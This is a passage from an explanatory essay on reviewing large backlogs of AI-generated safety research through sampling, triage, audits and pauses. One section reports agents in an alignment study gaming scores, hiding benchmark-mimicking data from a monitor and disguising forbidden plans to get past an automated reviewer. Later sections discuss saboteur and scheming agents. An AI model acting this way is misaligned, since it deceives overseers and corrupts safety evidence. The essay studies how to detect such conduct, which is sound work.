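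In the model, researchers know how good their work is but the journal editor doesn't. The editor sees only each submission's scope (roughly, how ambitious and elaborate it is) and sets a rule for how deeply reviewers will examine work of a given scope. Reviewers are volunteers who offer more time when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge.

Scope separates strong work from weak work only while it is hard to imitate. Suppose the treatment meant for ambitious work is worth 10 units of effort to a weak researcher, and the extra scope takes 12 units to produce. Imitation becomes worthwhile if AI reduces that effort to 3 units.

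The editor can respond by demanding more scope. In this example, the extra scope would have to more than triple before imitation required 10 units again, and reviewers would have to examine all of it. Alternatively, the editor can make imitation less rewarding by giving strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more. Both responses discourage imitation by using reviewer time that could have established more knowledge elsewhere.

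Achim proves that preserving a fixed advantage for strong work eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. Once work is easy enough to produce, making it easier still can't increase the knowledge that a given number of reviewer hours establishes, and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. Reviewers then see less benefit from their time and offer less of it, which adds to the loss. If, for example, 10% more reviewer time would establish 5% more knowledge, and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, the loss is a third larger than it would be if reviewers kept their hours the same.

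The decline can level off if the editor stops trying to distinguish strong researchers from weak ones. In the model, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge if the editor could observe quality directly, so the damage comes from the editor's poor information. It occurs even with a fixed number of researchers, whereas Liu and Tan's death spiral starts with a surge in submissions. A pause that only reduces the volume of work would not fix this, because scope would be just as easy to imitate afterwards.

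Achim cites evidence that surface signals have already changed. Kusumegi and colleagues found in 2025 that more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of later publication among manuscripts written with the help of language models, but a higher chance among those written without them. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, since journals make mistakes and some reviewers may dislike prose that sounds like AI. Even so, an editor who read polished manuscripts first would now favour the AI-assisted ones that are less likely to be published.

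Only part of Achim's model applies inside an AI company. Agents can imitate strong work without knowing that their own is weak, because training on human approval can teach them to make work look strong. But reviewers are less likely to withdraw, because the company pays them. The company can also inspect the code and records behind a report, so it is better placed than a journal to replace surface signals with better ones.

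Achim's remedies include checks that make each review faster and information about quality that the editor gets before assigning reviewers. That information becomes more valuable as papers become easier to produce. Submission fees can also help, but only if they rise with a paper's scope, since a flat fee is the same for modest and ambitious work. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged a fee, with a median of $143, and notes that such fees are usually flat. A company could get a similar effect by charging each team's budget for the hours spent reviewing its agents' reports.

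### Sorting by testing the work

An agent can redo an analysis and check whether the conclusion holds, which is a better guide than how polished the paper is. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tried this on 20 published studies based on SEER, a collection of US cancer records. An agent reproduced 77.4% of the studies' individual claims. Automated assessments then tested whether 579 fully reproduced findings would hold under other reasonable choices of analysis, and flagged 55 (9.5%) for experts.

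Experts examined ten of the flagged findings. In nine, they found no defensible alternative that changed the finding consequentially, and the tenth needed further investigation. The sorting reduced the number of findings for experts to review by about 90%, but most of those it sent them were false alarms. That may be acceptable if experts can dismiss false alarms quickly. A more serious concern is how many fragile findings were among the 524 that the system didn't flag, which can't be determined from the ten cases.

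Reproduction alone is a poor filter, because a program with a mistake in it can give the same wrong number every time. For the social science experiment in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) chose twelve published studies, several with known coding errors. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results of every study with only minor adjustments, so a system that passed any result it could reproduce would have passed the faulty studies too.

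### How well AI finds what matters

That experiment was designed mainly to compare people working with and without AI. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The 33 human-only teams used no AI, and the 35 AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves.

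| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-led result is out of date. It reflects ChatGPT as it was in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues called it a lower bound even for that time. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system replicated a 1996 study about as well as a human team that had spent about 45 hours on it. By June 2026, scores on CORE-Bench, a test of agents' ability to reproduce published results, had nearly reached their ceiling, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines what researchers could still learn from the test.

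The AI-assisted teams reproduced results almost as often as the human-only teams, but found fewer than half as many major errors, those that could affect a study's claims. They found slightly more minor errors, though that difference could be due to chance. A manager who tracked only the reproduction rate would have concluded that AI assistance did no harm. Better models may have closed the gap since then, but a laboratory can't assume so without counting the major errors its reviewers find with and without AI help.

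More recent evidence shows that AI can write good reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

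GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as that reviewer. Some of GPT-5.2's advantage may come from the limit of five criticisms per paper for each AI reviewer, since human reviewers made an average of 8.8. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

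The overlap between two reviewers' criticisms was 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% for pairs of people. Some overlap is good, since two careful readers should both notice a glaring flaw, but Kim and colleagues warn that a panel of AI reviewers would probably offer less variety than a panel of people. They also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers, three of which caused most of the incorrect criticisms: weak knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long documents, and treating minor issues as serious. The last would be especially damaging in triage because it would fill the pile for close reading with trivial problems.

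Writing a fair criticism of one paper is also easier than deciding which of a thousand outputs matter most. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports evidence closer to the second task, from a test of six recent models on work taken from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

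Both weaknesses matter for triage. A model that can't tell which findings are central to one project may also misjudge which outputs are central to a whole research programme, and a model that favours its own work may send too few of its outputs to a human reviewer. However, Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and a model trained to sort outputs might still do it well.

If a company rewards agents during training for getting past its sorting model, they could learn what the model overlooks. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 papers and policy documents, describes a similar problem in paper review. It reports controlled studies in which a manuscript got better reviews without any better evidence, and concludes that one-off tests can overstate the reliability of AI reviewers once authors can query them and adapt.

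### When an agent chooses the key papers

Suppose the sorter does well on every test the laboratory can devise, and picks ten of a thousand papers as the basis for a safety assessment. Reviewers read all ten closely and find them sound. They still can't tell whether those were the right ten without reading many of the others.

Having an agent select a few key papers makes the evidence much easier to combine, because people have fewer shared assumptions to trace. But Bowkis and colleagues object that people then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers are important.

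Triage can go wrong even if the agent is honest. If a model fails to detect when an experiment reveals its purpose to the system under test, it will make that mistake when it designs experiments and overlook it when it sorts them. The flawed outputs are then less likely to reach a person than if they had been picked at random. The agent could also discard a paper reporting odd behaviour in an unusual setting because it looked like a minor result.

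Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different way to shorten the reading, which they call compactification. An agent writes a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work. Another agent reads only those outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the outputs are scored by how accurate its predictions are. This tests whether the short version preserves the conclusions, but not whether they are correct. If a hundred papers share a mistake, a faithful short version of five papers will contain it too, though a person who missed it in the hundred might notice it in the five.

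### Checking the sorter

One response to the trust problem is to have models from different companies sort the outputs and send a person any they disagree about. If three sorters each miss 30% of the flawed outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about 3% of them. If they all miss the same ones, that stays at 30%. The AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues came from three companies, so using different suppliers did not remove the overlap. It does at least keep a model from sorting its own work, which Epoch's results give good reason to avoid.

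People can also draw a few outputs at random from the discard pile and review them in depth. The sorter can't influence the draw, so it can't selectively keep its mistakes out of the sample. A small sample can reveal that the sorter often leaves flawed work unread, though it will usually miss a single dangerous paper. If reviewers are limited by how well they understand the work, finding no flaws in the sample is only weak evidence that the rest of the pile is sound.

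Another response is to record how the parts of a research programme depend on each other. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose a shared map that links the programme's questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Each entry records whether a person or an AI contributed it and whether anyone has checked it. The most important entries also name a responsible reviewer. At set points called decision gates, work stops until people have checked everything the next step relies on or an accountable person explicitly accepts what remains unchecked.

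In one example, a researcher's claim rests on an assumption that an AI supplied, and someone has checked both. The AI then proposes a second claim based on the first. The second claim hasn't been tested yet, so the gate stays closed. If it fails the test, or if someone later revises the assumption, every claim and outcome that depends on the failed claim or revised assumption goes back for review. The map also shows circular arguments, in which several claims seem to support one another but have no independent evidence.

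Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" to mean the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a result. An unread output creates this debt only when someone builds on it or bases a decision on it. A laboratory can therefore use a short pause to work backwards through the map from its next important decision, reading only what that decision depends on. For the release decision in the table, that means reading four outputs. The other six can wait, provided that nobody uses them.

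The proposal is an untested idea from a commentary, and much depends on who draws the map. Celik and Al-Hashimi would let agents draft it but require people to validate it. A reviewer can check a link on the map fairly easily by opening both outputs and seeing whether one uses the other, but noticing a missing link is much harder. Software can recover some missing links from records of which program read which file, but no such record exists when ten papers rely on the same unstated theory of how agents behave.

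## How much protection a deep review of a sample gives

After triage, most outputs are still unread. A laboratory can estimate how far it can rely on them by having people review a random sample in depth. The sample has to be random because the outputs that reviewers consider most important may be better or worse than the others.

Suppose a pause begins with 1,000 unreviewed outputs and lasts long enough for 50 deep reviews. At 20 hours each, the reviews take 1,000 hours, or five weeks for the staff in the backlog example.

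### The chance of finding a flaw

Let f be the share of outputs that contain a certain kind of flaw, d the detection rate and n the number of outputs that people review. A randomly chosen output has the flaw with probability f, and the reviewer then finds it with probability d. One review therefore finds the flaw with probability fd and fails to find it with probability 1 − fd. If the reviews are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

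P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

The formula ignores the fact that nobody reviews the same output twice, which changes the results here by less than one percentage point.

If ten of the outputs have unrelated flaws, f is 1%. Reviewers who never miss a flaw would find at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. At d = 0.3, roughly the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found major errors in two hours, the chance is 14%. The table gives results for other cases.

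| Flaws among the 1,000 outputs | d = 1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.01 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fatal flaw in one output | 5% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Ten outputs with unrelated flaws | 40% | 14% | 0.5% | 0% |
| One error shared by 400 outputs | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 18% | 0% |

Sampling works well against common errors that reviewers can recognise. For example, if 400 experiments used the same faulty test, about 20 of the 50 reviewed outputs would contain it, and reviewers would need to notice it only once.

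A sample gives almost no protection against a single fatal flaw, because the flawed output has a 95% chance of being left out. If reviewers know which output matters most, they can read it and find a flaw in it with probability d, which is twenty times the chance that a random sample gives them. If d is zero, as it may be when the work relies on a mistaken theory that the reviewers also believe, even reading all 1,000 outputs wouldn't reveal the flaw.

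The 99.8% figure assumes that every review is an independent chance to notice the shared error. That is too optimistic if noticing it depends on who is reading. Suppose 30% of reviewers would always recognise the error and the rest never would. One person who read all 50 outputs would have a 30% chance of finding it, while ten people who read five outputs each would have a 97% chance. For shared errors, a laboratory may therefore gain more from a mixed group of reviewers than from a larger sample.

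A laboratory could also review fewer outputs for longer. The time-limited reviewer from the earlier example finds 37% of flaws in 20 hours and 60% in 40. In 1,000 hours of review, reading 50 outputs for 20 hours each gives a 17% chance of finding at least one of the ten unrelated flaws, while reading 25 outputs for 40 hours each gives 14%. The larger sample is slightly better because this reviewer finds flaws fastest in the first hours. It would be much worse than the smaller sample if reviewers needed 30 hours just to understand an output.

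### What a clean sample proves

If the 50 reviews find nothing, many of the other outputs could still be flawed. To see how many, set the chance of a clean result to 5%:

(1 − fd)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so fd = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, and f ≈ 0.058/d.

At d = 1, if more than 5.8% of the outputs were flawed, reviewers would have found at least one flaw more than 95% of the time. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the outputs are flawed. At d = 0.3 the limit is about 19%, or 190 outputs, and at d = 0.1 it is 58%. If d is below 0.058, a clean sample can't rule out any flaw rate at that confidence level, because reviewers would have a better than 5% chance of finding no flaws even if every output had one.

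A laboratory therefore needs to estimate d, for instance by planting errors, before it can interpret a clean sample. Reviewers who think they catch every error but catch only 30% will report a limit of 6% when their evidence supports a limit of 19%.

Even 6% is a loose limit for safety research, because it allows nearly 60 flawed outputs out of 1,000. To show that fewer than 1% are flawed, perfect reviewers would have to read about 260 outputs. Reviewers with d = 0.3 would have to read about 860, which saves little over reading them all.

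When reviewers do find flaws, their count also understates the true number. If a review catches a flawed output 30% of the time (d = 0.3), three findings in 50 reviews suggest that 20% of the outputs are flawed (3/50 ÷ 0.3), although with so few findings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 55%.

### What to do about the other 950 outputs

Correcting only the flaws that reviewers find in the sample gives very little protection. At d = 0.3, reviewers find an average of 1.5% of all the flaws. Most of the protection has to come from what the laboratory does with the outputs that nobody reviewed.

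Manufacturers have dealt with this problem for about a century. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) described how a buyer can decide whether to accept a batch of goods, called a lot, by testing part of it. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) provided tables of sampling plans for products used in the Bell telephone system.

Under one plan for a lot of 1,000 pieces, an inspector tests 170 chosen at random. If at most two are defective, the buyer accepts the lot. If three or more are defective, the inspector tests the other 830, and someone corrects or replaces every defective piece. A lot with 3% defective pieces has a 10% chance of passing on the sample alone. If the maker's usual defect rate is 0.45%, only 4.2% of lots fail the sample test, so inspectors test an average of 205 pieces per lot.

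Dodge and Romig also worked out a plan that tests only 75 pieces and allows no defects. It gives the same protection, but it fails 28.7% of good lots, so inspectors test an average of 340 pieces. A laboratory that rejected a whole batch of research over any flaw would have the same problem. If 2% of its outputs normally had flaws, reviewers who read 50 per batch and caught every flaw would reject 64% of batches.

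The full inspection after a failed sample removes the defects from bad lots, and because it is expensive, it also gives the maker a reason to improve production. According to Dodge and Romig, this incentive enforced quality control during manufacture in the Bell System. A laboratory could copy it by keeping a team's agents idle until the team has dealt with the cause of a failed sample.

The rest of the method is harder to copy because Dodge and Romig assumed that inspection "never overlooks a defect". Under the first plan, an inspector who caught only 30% of defects would accept a lot with 3% defective pieces about 80% of the time, instead of 10%. When a lot did fail, the full inspection would miss most of its defects.

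Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors could test every piece if necessary. A laboratory takes a sample because it can't review everything, and in the example, reviewing the other 950 outputs would take the staff 95 weeks. The pieces in a lot should also be similar and come from a common source, whereas one batch of research may include work by different agents on unrelated problems. Dodge and Romig's partial remedy for uneven lots was to sample each part of the lot in proportion to its size. A laboratory can do the same with its projects, but it then has only a few reviews for each.

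Finally, they noted that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics vital to how a product works, if inspectors can check every piece. The outputs behind a decision to release a model are vital in this way, and there are few enough to check them all.

A laboratory that can't inspect the whole batch can instead discard it and have agents redo the work, or work out what caused the flaw and search the other outputs for it. Redoing the work may take only days, but the same agents could make the same mistake again. Searching matters most for shared errors. If 400 outputs share an error and d = 0.01, correcting only what reviewers find would fix an average of 0.2 outputs. If a single finding leads to a search that locates every copy, the average rises to about 73, because reviewers have an 18% chance of finding at least one copy, and one is enough to fix all 400. But a search only works if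 someone can describe the error precisely enough to look for it.

### Why election audits can rely on a sample

A company deciding whether a model is safe to release cares more about that overall conclusion than about the quality of each output. Risk-limiting election audits test a conclusion of this kind. Officials examine a random sample of paper ballots to check that the reported winner really won. If the sample isn't convincing, they examine more, and if necessary they count every ballot by hand.

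Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, define such an audit by two properties. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit must lead to a correction with probability at least 1 − α, where α is called the risk limit. It must also never change a correct result. They point out that officials could satisfy this definition without sampling, by counting every ballot with probability 1 − α and otherwise doing nothing. With a 5% risk limit, that would mean a full count in 95% of elections. The protection comes from the full count, and the sample lets officials skip it when the evidence for the reported result is strong.

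Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, after the Democrat won a Senate race by about 12 percentage points. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026).

A simplified calculation shows why a small sample can be enough. In a two-candidate race, a 12-point lead means the winner has 56% of the votes. Suppose auditors draw 400 ballots and find that 224, also 56%, are for the reported winner. If the race had really been a tie, a count that high would occur only about 1% of the time, and even less often if the reported winner had lost. The number of ballots needed depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the state. A one-point lead would require about 144 times as many ballots for the same assurance.

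The Texas election had such a large margin that a few miscounted ballots can't change the winner, since every ballot counts equally. Two commentators called for a full count because the audit looks at only a fraction of the votes, but their objection is weak for an election like this. It would be a good objection to sampling safety research, where one faulty test among 1,000 outputs can reverse the conclusion even if the other 999 are sound.

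Safety research also has no equivalent of a full hand count, because even reading all of it wouldn't give a final answer. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that a full hand count shows the right election outcome by definition, and that officials generally shouldn't overturn a result on statistical grounds alone.

Checking that records are complete and accurate is the part of election auditing that a laboratory can copy most directly. Bernhard and colleagues recommend starting with a "compliance audit" to check that the paper ballots are complete and intact, since counting from an unreliable set can confirm the wrong winner. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) calls a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there isn't strong evidence that the records are accurate. Auditors also need an accurate list of how many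 ballots are in each batch, because small errors in it can invalidate the guarantee of the most efficient audits, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026).

For automated research, the corresponding record is a list of everything the agents ran, including failures. Suppose an agent runs an experiment 20 times and submits a report only on the best run. A reviewer could study that report for weeks without finding an error, because the evidence against its conclusion is in the 19 unreported runs. A pause helps a little, because the laboratory can copy all the logs after the agents have stopped and then draw its sample, so that no agent can change its work after learning which outputs people will read.

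### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, describes a real case with more research to review than the example. Agents proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than people could have inspected by rerunning them.

For each failure, such as deception or flattery of the user, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a survey of earlier research that other agents had written. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before getting results, so that it couldn't later change the explanation to fit them. An AI monitor then checked the code against the rules. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on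 three to five safety benchmarks. The agents shared their scores and code, then tried again.

In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, which the study's organisers implemented and tested. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

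That comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts at each failure. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. The study is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher, but weaker evidence that a single idea from an agent is better than one from a person.

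The study excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, because the agents had cheated or tried to. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating:

- In 26 runs, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, an agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to keep the monitor from noticing.
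- In 8, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer.

Only one of these runs reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the runs produced a method that the study recommends.

AI models, rather than people reviewing a sample, found these cases. Claude Sonnet 5 read the record of every run in sections, including the agents' written reasoning, and rated how suspicious each section was from 1 to 5. A single rating of 4 or higher flagged the run. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged run in full to confirm that the agent had cheated.

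If people had instead read 50 runs chosen at random, they would have had about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 39. At d = 0.3, their chance of both including and recognising one would have been about 31%. The sample would have had only a 22% chance of including any of the eight attempts to deceive the reviewer, which are arguably the most worrying. An automated scan of every run is clearly better than a small human sample for kinds of cheating that somebody can describe in advance.

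The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. To estimate how much they missed, people would have to review some of the 1,562 runs that the monitors cleared. Even if people reviewed 50 of those runs without error and found no cheating, there could still be about 90 undetected cases, more than twice the number the monitors caught. The study also acknowledges that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent more determined to score well might manipulate the evaluation itself without revealing the plan in its written reasoning.

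The agents' methods for fixing the same failure were also very similar. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. If one of these approaches has a hidden weakness, nearly every output on that failure shares it, and a reviewer learns little more from reading 50 of them than from reading five. Catching the weakness then depends far more on whether reviewers can recognise it than on how many outputs they read.

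The benchmarks are another possible source of shared error, since the agents optimised against them. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and can choose badly.

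Some additional experiments show how to deal with an anticipated weakness. In one, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve a larger model on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, so the organisers tested every submission for unnecessary refusals. Of 340 scored submissions, 73 failed at least one automatic check, 69 of them because of refusals. The highest-scoring submission was among these. A random sample might have revealed the problem, but only checking every submission could ensure that none of the affected ones won.

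This study recommends only ten methods, one for each failure, so people could sensibly review all of them in depth. They could then spend their remaining time reading a random sample of the other runs to learn how the agents usually behave.

### Judging the work and judging the agents

Learning how the agents behave gives people some evidence about work they haven't read. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other experts reviewed it.

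Most people do both at once. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary person would find it hard to invent. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence. A manager's checks may catch an employee's accidental bugs but not ones the employee has hidden on purpose. The checks are still enough if the manager has good evidence that the employee isn't trying to hide anything.

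A deep review of 50 outputs evaluates those outputs directly, but it is evidence about the other 950 only through what it shows about the process that produced them. Suppose reviewers begin with even odds that the agents are careful, with flaws in 1% of their outputs, or careless, with flaws in 20%. If a review catches a flaw with probability d = 0.3, careful agents would pass all 50 reviews 86% of the time, and careless ones 4.5% of the time. A clean sample of one output in twenty would therefore lower the chance that the agents are careless from 50% to about 5%.

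The same sample gives almost no protection against a deliberate saboteur. An agent that corrupted one crucial output and did perfect work on the other 999 would pass all 50 reviews 98.5% of the time. Careful agents pass less often, so a clean sample would slightly raise the odds that an agent is a saboteur rather than a careful worker. Reviewers would need other evidence about the agents' intentions, for example from tools that examine the model's internals.

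Carlsmith treats evaluating a process as a question of how an AI's behaviour generalises. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it will do at level 3. Reviewers who understand only part of an agent's work could similarly sample the tasks they can judge well, where d is high, and use the results to decide how far to trust the agent on the rest.

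The approach depends on the agent behaving the same way on the harder tasks. Carlsmith warns that it fails with a scheming AI, which could behave badly only where people can't check. An honest agent might also do well on tasks with a clear score but poorly on those that need judgement. A low rate of cheating in Anthropic's study is some evidence about how the same agents would behave in similar experiments with another benchmark, but much weaker evidence about how they would assess a new model's safety.

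Replacing the model has a similar effect. If a laboratory reviews 50 outputs during a pause and then restarts with a newer model, the reviews still apply to the old outputs, but the new model's mistakes may be different or better hidden, so the laboratory would need to review a fresh sample. Reviewing another 50 outputs at ten a week would take five weeks, so a laboratory that changed its model every month would never finish a sample before the next model arrived.

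## What a pause can achieve besides clearing the backlog

A laboratory can use a pause to keep unreviewed results out of later work and to improve its reviewing, even if nobody ever reads most of the backlog. The first benefit bears on the fourth premise of the argument for a pause, that people act on what reviewers find before anyone uses the results.

### How one wrong result spreads

Suppose an agent reports on Monday that it has built a reliable detector for deception by AI models, but the detector catches only obvious lies. On Tuesday, a second agent uses it to remove deceptive examples from a dataset, and on Wednesday a third agent trains a model on that dataset. On Thursday, a fourth agent tests the model with the same detector and reports that it almost never deceives. On Friday, a manager relies on that report and releases the model.

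If a reviewer finds the mistake the following Monday, the company can withdraw the model and redo the other work, but customers will already have used the model for three days.

A pause on use ends the chain on the first Monday, because nobody may clean data with the detector until a person has approved it. The mistake stays in one report. This works even if nobody understands the detector or suspects a fault, because people only have to know that nobody has approved it.

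A pause on production does less. If it begins on Thursday evening, the agents stop, but the manager already has the fourth agent's report and can still act on it. If it begins on Monday evening, the second agent cleans the dataset on the first day after the restart instead of Tuesday. The pause prevents the damage only if a reviewer reads the right report and finds the mistake before the agents start again.

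How far an error spreads depends on how often agents reuse the faulty result. Let r be the average number of new outputs to which each faulty output passes its error, and suppose each round of reuse takes a day. After k days, the expected number of faulty outputs is

1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ.

At r = 2, one faulty output becomes 63 after five days, while at r = 0.5 the total never reaches two. The studies in the alphaXiv experiment cited each other in chains no longer than chance would produce, so r was probably low there. r would be much higher for a benchmark that every agent in a laboratory tries to improve on.

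A pause on use also delays sound results. A laboratory can shorten that delay by letting agents try out unreviewed outputs in a closed project, as long as everything they build there also counts as unreviewed. Agents could experiment with the detector on Tuesday, but nobody could use it to train a model for customers or cite it in a release decision. If reviewers later approved the detector, agents would already have done some of the follow-up work.

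The weak point is approval, because reviewers can approve flawed outputs without noticing the flaws. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs have a serious flaw, and reviewers would find 15% of the flaws, like the reviewers in the earlier example who were limited by comprehension. If they approve every output in which they find no flaw, they approve the 90 sound outputs and an average of 8.5 flawed ones. The share with flaws falls only from 10% of all outputs to 8.6% of approved ones.

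Reviewers could instead approve only outputs that they can explain and whose behaviour they can predict. If 20% of the sound outputs and 2% of the flawed ones met that standard, they would approve 18 sound outputs and an average of 0.2 flawed ones, so about 1% of the approved outputs would be flawed. They would also hold back 72 sound outputs. That standard would be too strict for charting tools, but it may be reasonable for the evidence behind a model's release. A pause on use can therefore protect a laboratory whose reviewers don't understand the work, as long as they are willing to withhold approval.

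### Using the time to improve review

A four-week pause gives the staff in the backlog example 800 hours, enough to review 40 outputs. Suppose they spend those hours building tools that cut a deep review from 20 hours to 16. They can then review 12.5 outputs a week instead of 10, and after 16 weeks the extra reviews make up for the 40 they skipped. The gain continues after that, although agents could still run only 12.5% of the time, up from 10%, without adding to the backlog.

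A pause could give reviewers time to help build useful tools, such as one that reruns any experiment from its records or one that searches all the agents' code for a mistake someone has already found. A company could pay people to build these tools without stopping its agents, but reviewers know best what they need, and they have little time to help while new work keeps arriving. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers under pressure to get through large volumes quickly are less likely to catch mistakes.

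Training is less certain to help, since the benefits of the *BMJ*'s short course were no longer apparent after six months. A laboratory could at least use the pause to test which review methods work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that researchers have solved too recently for the agents to have learned the solutions in training. Teams of non-experts and agents would use different structures and review methods, and the organisers would compare how often each arrangement reached the right answer. Even a small trial could stop a company from adopting a review procedure merely because it looks thorough.

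Repeating experiments can catch some errors even if nobody understands the method being tested. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless training methods and reports any that appear to work at the usual 5% significance level. It has a 64% chance of reporting at least one false success (1 − 0.95²⁰). If someone reruns one of these false successes on fresh data, it has only a 5% chance of appearing to work again.

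Rerunning a test can't expose a fault in the test, because a faulty deception detector would miss the same lies again. A reviewer would need another way to measure deception, such as planting lies and counting how many the detector catches. Checks like these need computers, and often agents. A company that shuts down all its agents will have to skip the checks that need them or do those checks by hand.

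### Condensing the research

A pause also gives people a fixed body of work to condense. Bowkis and colleagues propose one way to do this, called compactification. One agent writes a few new outputs and is scored on how well a second agent can predict the original papers' conclusions from them.

These outputs can include new experiments as well as summaries. For example, the first agent could run one experiment that settles a question on which twenty earlier ones gave only hints. Bowkis and colleagues propose repeating the exercise periodically and training agents to score well at it. People would have less to read and fewer related pieces of evidence to combine in a safety assessment. But if agents keep producing 100 outputs a week, a condensed version of 900 outputs covers only 90% of the research a week later.

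Counting correct predictions can overrate a condensed version. Suppose 95 of 100 papers conclude that a model doesn't deceive its users, and five find that it does in long conversations. An agent that has read nothing can predict "no deception" every time and be right about 95 papers. A condensed version that left out the long conversations would therefore score 95%, despite omitting the most important finding.

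The organisers could subtract the score that the second agent gets without reading anything. The version that omits the finding would then score zero, and a version that conveys it perfectly would score five percentage points. They could also give important conclusions more weight. If each of the five counted 20 times as much as an ordinary paper, the version that omits them would score 49% before any subtraction. But somebody would have to decide which conclusions deserve more weight, and triage is difficult because it requires the same judgement.

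A second problem is that the writer and the reader may be copies of the same model. The reader could then recover conclusions from background knowledge or from subtle cues that mean nothing to a person. Training agents to raise the score could make this more common. To guard against this, a laboratory could give the condensed version to a human reviewer, ask for predictions about ten randomly chosen papers, and check them against the papers. That would also show whether the reviewer had understood the condensed version.

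A prediction score can't show that the conclusions are true, unlike the proof checker that checked the shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bowkis and colleagues present compactification as an idea for future research, so a laboratory that tried it during a pause would also be testing the method.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

Biologists once used a pause mainly to write rules. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Some of the experiments would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Others would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into forms that could multiply inside bacteria.

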